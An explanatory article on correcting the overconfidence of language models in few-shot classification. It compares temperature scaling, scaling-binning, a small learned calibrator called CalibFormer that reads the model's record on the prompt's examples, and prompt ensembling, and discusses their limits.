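| Task | Uncorrected | Temperature: zero-shot | Temperature: per *k* | Temperature: per prompt | Binning: zero-shot | Binning: per *k* | Binning: per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.099 | 0.087 | 0.082 | 0.077 | 0.052 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
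| CB | 0.209 | 0.177 | 0.196 | 0.159 | 0.110 | 0.098 | 0.099 |
| RTE | 0.122 | 0.120 | 0.120 | 0.087 | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0.097 |
| AG News | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.012 | 0.009 | 0.014 |
| Average | 0.130 | 0.123 | 0.119 | 0.101 | 0.067 | 0.053 | 0.055 |

Temperature scaling helped little unless each prompt had its own temperature. On AG News with three examples, using the temperature fitted without examples raised the calibration error from 0.121 to 0.160. A correction fitted for one number of examples can be wrong for another, so it may need refitting when examples are added.

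Scaling-binning did much better, but 17 of its 72 individual results have errors above 0.1. Zhang and colleagues write that it brings errors below that level. Eleven of the 17 are on CB, with a maximum of 0.130, and six are on RTE, with a maximum of 0.117. The CB test is too small for its results to prove much. The RTE results are more worrying because, with a separate fit for each prompt, the corrected error rose with every larger prompt, from 0.077 without examples to 0.117 with eight, close to the uncorrected error of 0.120. Temperature scaling per prompt worked better on RTE.

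The best errors on SST-2 seem almost too low. With four examples, the error after binning was 0.004 or 0.005 when the fit used prompts of the same length. On the 1,821 reviews in the SST-2 test set, a perfectly calibrated model that is right 95% of the time, with its confidences spread evenly over ten bins, would have an error of about 0.013 by chance alone. The corrected confidences may have been so similar that nearly all of them fell in one or two bins. They would then be calibrated but of little use for finding the wrong answers, which AUROC would show.

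Both methods need labelled data outside the prompt. Someone who has only a dozen labelled examples and has put them all in the prompt can't use either method in this form.

### The examples as a hidden validation set

The examples in a prompt can be used to check a model, like a validation set (labelled questions kept aside for this purpose), because their correct labels are known. A language model computes a prediction at every position in a text, so just before each example's label, it gives every possible label a probability based on the earlier examples. Comparing these predictions with the correct labels gives a short record of how reliable the model is on this task.

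Suppose a prompt contains six labelled reviews, and the model's predictions for them were as follows:

| Example | Confidence | Right? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | no |
| 2 | 0.90 | yes |
| 3 | 0.95 | no |
| 4 | 0.90 | yes |
| 5 | 0.95 | yes |
| 6 | 0.90 | yes |

The average confidence is 0.88, but only four of the six predictions (67%) are right. If the model labels a new review with a confidence of 0.95, that number is probably too high. Temperature scaling can use the six examples to correct it. The temperature that gives the six true labels the highest total log probability is about 2.6, and it lowers the new confidence from 0.95 to 0.75.

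A correction based on such a short record is sensitive to each prediction. If the third prediction had been right, the best temperature would have been 0.84, and the new confidence would have risen to 0.97. For a model that is right 70% of the time, the share of right predictions in the record has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points with five examples, 10 with twenty and 3 with two hundred.

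The model also makes its first prediction with no examples before it and its second with only one, while the test question comes after all of them. If accuracy and confidence change quickly over the first few examples, the early predictions are a poor guide to both on the test question.

Dhar and colleagues therefore tried a second version of temperature scaling, in which the model predicts each example's label from about half of the other examples, chosen at random. This takes an extra prediction for every example. Gundem and colleagues get the data for their label correction in a similar way. They leave out some of the examples, have the model predict their labels from the rest, and repeat this with different selections and orders.

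### How CalibFormer works

A person who has seen many such records would not react as strongly to one wrong answer as the fitted temperature does. Dhar and colleagues built a small model, CalibFormer, that learns from a large number of records how much to correct. It doesn't read the text of the prompt. For each example, and then for the test question, it receives five numbers:

1. the probability of the model's most likely label;
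2. the probability of its second most likely label;
3. whether its previous prediction was right (1 or 0);
4. the probability it gave to the previous example's true label;
5. the squared error of that probability, which is one minus the probability, squared.

In the record above, the third prediction was wrong with a confidence of 0.95, so the true label had a probability of 0.05. At the fourth example, CalibFormer would receive 0.90, 0.10, 0, 0.05 and 0.90. The first example has no predecessor, so neutral values fill the last three places.

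A causal transformer, in which each position can use only itself and earlier positions, uses this sequence to estimate the probability that the current prediction is right. It has 12 layers and 0.61 million parameters, about a ten-thousandth as many as the models it corrects. All five inputs lie between 0 and 1 regardless of the task or its number of labels, so the same network can handle two labels or sixty.

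To train the network, Dhar and colleagues ran three language models (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b) on ten classification tasks. They collected 5,000 sequences for each pair of model and task, each with twenty examples and a test question. The training loss counts only predictions from the sixth position on, which pushes the network to rely on the record rather than memorise how hard each task is.

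The three models were overconfident in similar ways, so the researchers also created artificial records. In some, they rescaled the model's logits. In others, they flattened the model's probabilities by varying amounts and replaced the real labels with labels drawn at random from the result. With no flattening, the model would be perfectly calibrated, because a label it gives 90% would come up 90% of the time. Strong flattening produces a record in which the model is severely overconfident.

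CalibFormer's output is a single number, the corrected confidence. To get probabilities for all the labels, the researchers search for the factor $T$ that gives the top label exactly this confidence:

$$\max_j \,\mathrm{softmax}(T \cdot z)_j = \hat c$$

Here $z$ stands for the model's logits and $\hat c$ for the corrected confidence. Suppose three labels have probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and CalibFormer outputs 0.60. The search finds a $T$ of about 0.51, which changes the probabilities to 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15.

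The conversion never changes the top label, so accuracy stays the same. It also limits how far confidence can fall. If CalibFormer gives a prediction on a two-label task a 30% chance of being right, the corrected confidence can't go below 50%, even though it would make more sense to pick the other label.

### Results on unseen models and tasks

Dhar and colleagues tested CalibFormer on eight tasks and four models not used in its training. The table gives average ECE in percent. In the column headings, "sequential" means a temperature fitted to predictions from the preceding examples, and "held-out" means one fitted to predictions from half of the other examples.

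| Model and choice of examples | Uncorrected | Temperature, sequential | Temperature, held-out | CalibFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, random | 25.7 | 9.1 | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| Phi-4-mini, similar | 18.3 | 8.4 | 8.6 | 6.1 |
| Gemma 4, random | 20.9 | 7.6 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Gemma 4, similar | 18.0 | 7.0 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3.5, random | 10.2 | 7.3 | 7.5 | 4.9 |
| Qwen3.5, similar | 8.3 | 6.6 | 6.8 | 4.9 |
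| Gemini 2.5 Flash, random | 12.2 | 8.2 | 6.7 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, similar | 10.2 | 8.0 | 6.6 | 4.0 |

CalibFormer has the lowest average in every row. Some of the remaining error is noise. On 300 questions, even a perfectly calibrated model with 80% confidence in every answer would show almost 2 points of error by chance, and more if its confidences varied.

Most of the improvement comes from the hidden validation set rather than from the transformer. For Phi-4-mini with random examples, plain temperature scaling removes 16.6 of the 18.5 points that CalibFormer removes. Averaged over the three open models with five to fifteen examples, ECE was 18.1% without correction, 5.4% with CalibFormer, and 5.7% with logistic regression on averages of the same kinds of numbers that CalibFormer uses. A version of CalibFormer that received only the confidences and whether each prediction was right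 reached 5.5%.

Temperature scaling looks far more effective here than it did on Llama 2, in large part because Phi-4-mini and Gemma 4 started out badly overconfident and had more error to correct. Llama 2's average error was only 13% before correction. After correction, the errors are similar, at 7 to 9% for the three open models and 10% for Llama 2 with a temperature per prompt.

A stronger reason to prefer CalibFormer is its Brier score. With random examples, sequential temperature scaling lowered ECE for both Qwen3.5 and Gemini but worsened the multi-class Brier score, from 0.308 to 0.321 for Qwen3.5 and from 0.246 to 0.261 for Gemini. CalibFormer improved it to 0.298 and 0.223. The fragile record is a likely cause, because every test question had its own prompt and therefore its own temperature, and chance differences between these temperatures would mix up the order of the confidences.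 The confidences could then be right on average but less useful for picking out wrong answers.

CalibFormer did worse than no correction in a few cases, all with Qwen3.5, which was the best calibrated of the four models before correction. On the counterfactual reviews, ECE rose from 4.9% to 5.4% with random examples and from 4.3% to 6.3% with similar ones. On medical questions with similar examples, it rose from 4.4% to 5.6%. Dhar and colleagues describe such differences as generally within the standard error. This is doubtful for the two-point rise, since the standard deviations over ten runs were only 0.8 and 1.1 points and the Brier score also got worse.

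Temperature scaling beat CalibFormer in a few other cases, including the two tasks on which Phi-4-mini had its highest errors with random examples. The sequential version cut the error from 46.5% to 8.1% on harmful requests, compared with 9.3% for CalibFormer, and from 36.4% to 11.6% on whether to call a tool, compared with 13.1%. CalibFormer's training data may have contained few records this poorly calibrated, even with the artificial ones included.

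### More examples make the correction better

As the number of examples grew, Phi-4-mini's uncorrected ECE improved only slightly, but its error after recalibration fell for every recalibration method compared. This matters when choosing how many examples to use, because adding examples helps mainly by giving the recalibration method more data.

This pattern is weaker in the averages over all three open models. Uncorrected ECE fell from 19.0% with three to ten examples in the prompt to 18.1% with five to fifteen, while CalibFormer's fell from 6.0% to 5.4%. The relative drop in corrected error was about twice as large (9% against 5%), though the drop in percentage points was slightly smaller. These averages probably understate the effect, because the two ranges overlap and noise keeps the corrected error from getting close to zero.

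CalibFormer corrects the language model's confidence using information the model already had. The model read the same examples and labels, and it produced the probabilities that CalibFormer receives. An ideal Bayesian learner with the right prior would need no correction on average, but these models can make several confident mistakes on the examples and remain just as confident about the next question.

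Part of the gain could also come from lowering every confidence regardless of the record, which a calibrator can learn to do if instruction-tuned models are nearly always overconfident. A useful control would be one fixed temperature for each model, applied to all tasks and prompts. But a fixed correction shouldn't improve as the record grows, so the improvement with more examples is evidence that the record matters.

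### Averaging over several prompts

Another way to correct confidence is to ask the same question with several versions of the prompt. Dhar and colleagues tested a method from Jung and colleagues (2025) that averages the model's probabilities over five random orders of the same examples. If three orders give "positive" 95% and the other two give "negative" 95%, the average for "positive" is 59%, which is a much better guide to how confident to be than the result of any single run.

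For Phi-4-mini, averaging over example orders lowered average ECE from 25.7% to 21.4% with random examples and from 18.3% to 14.1% with similar ones. Accuracy rose by almost a point. ECE fell from 15.3% to 8.4% on the counterfactual reviews, but only from 21.8% to 21.2% on medical questions. Averaging can't help when a model is confidently wrong in every order.

Averaging also cannot raise a model's confidence above its average across the individual example orders, because the highest probability in an average can never exceed the average of the highest probabilities. It can only lower that confidence or leave it unchanged, so it would tend to make calibration worse for an underconfident model, such as LLaMA on SST-2. It also takes five passes through the language model for every question, while CalibFormer adds one pass through a tiny network when the label probabilities for the examples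 are available.

Li and colleagues vary more than the order. Their self-ensembling method gives Flan-T5 the same question with different sets of three examples, different wordings of the instructions, or both, and then combines the results. They compare three rules for combining them. Suppose four versions of the prompt give the label "hate" probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 on a two-label task:

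- The mean rule averages all four, which gives 0.73.
- The majority rule keeps only the versions that agree with the winning label, which gives 0.90.
- The maximum rule takes each label's highest probability from any version, 0.9 for "hate" and 0.8 for the other label, and rescales them to add up to one, which gives 0.53.

The maximum rule lowered ECE most. When both the examples and the wording varied, it cut ECE from 0.476 to 0.193 on political manifestos and from 0.271 to 0.160 on hate speech. The mean rule lowered it to 0.354 and 0.237. The majority rule slightly raised ECE, as the illustration would suggest, since that rule discards the disagreement. Li and colleagues report an average ECE reduction of 43% across all their ways of adapting the model, including fine-tuning.

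The maximum rule's success may be due more to the tasks than to the rule itself. One version that gives a different answer is enough to pull the result close to an even split, which helps when a model is confident and often wrong. On the eight-category manifestos task, Flan-T5's macro-F1 was only 13%, and it fell to 11% with the maximum rule. The rule could make a model badly underconfident on a task it does well. The paper also contains impossible ECE values for two other tasks, so its exact figures need independent support.

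Self-ensembling needs no labelled data beyond the examples, but each version of the prompt requires another pass through the model. Li and colleagues point out that users can apply other corrections to the combined result.

### Tasks and prompts outside the tests

CalibFormer works only for classification, where a prediction is either right or wrong. Summaries and translations would have to be scored for quality instead, and Dhar and colleagues consider it unclear what calibration would mean for such scores.

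When examples include worked explanations, the model's record on them can make it look more reliable than it is. Each label in the prompt follows an explanation that leads to the correct answer, so the model will usually predict the label correctly. On the test question, it has to follow its own explanation, which may be wrong.

The method also needs the model's label probabilities. Many companies' interfaces don't return them for text inside the prompt, so a user has to make one extra call for every example. With eight examples, that means nine calls per question instead of one. Gemini's interface returned at most twenty token probabilities at a time, and the researchers tested Gemini on four tasks with no more than five labels each.

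If an interface doesn't return probabilities, repeated sampling can be used to estimate them. CalibFormer still worked well for Phi-4-mini when each set of probabilities was estimated from twenty sampled labels. With eight examples, however, this takes 180 samples per question.

A company that uses one fixed prompt needs much less computation, because it has to compute the record only once. But an unlucky record would then affect every answer in the same direction. In the published tests, each question had a new prompt, so lucky and unlucky records could cancel out in the average. A company with a fixed prompt would therefore have to check the corrected confidence on some of its own labelled questions.

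The tested prompts were also short. CalibFormer's training sequences had twenty examples, the comparisons between versions of the method used three to fifteen, and the tests on Gemini used five, six or eight. Dhar and colleagues chose a positional encoding that they expect to work for other lengths. But Liu and colleagues' small regression transformers, which used a standard encoding, gave much worse uncertainty estimates on sequences longer than those they were trained on.

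Even so, a hidden validation set should be most valuable in long prompts. In a prompt with 500 examples, the model makes the last 200 predictions after seeing at least 300 examples, so it is in nearly the same state as when it answers the test question. If the model is right 70% of the time, those 200 predictions would measure its accuracy to within about three percentage points, which is enough to fit a temperature without a trained calibrator.
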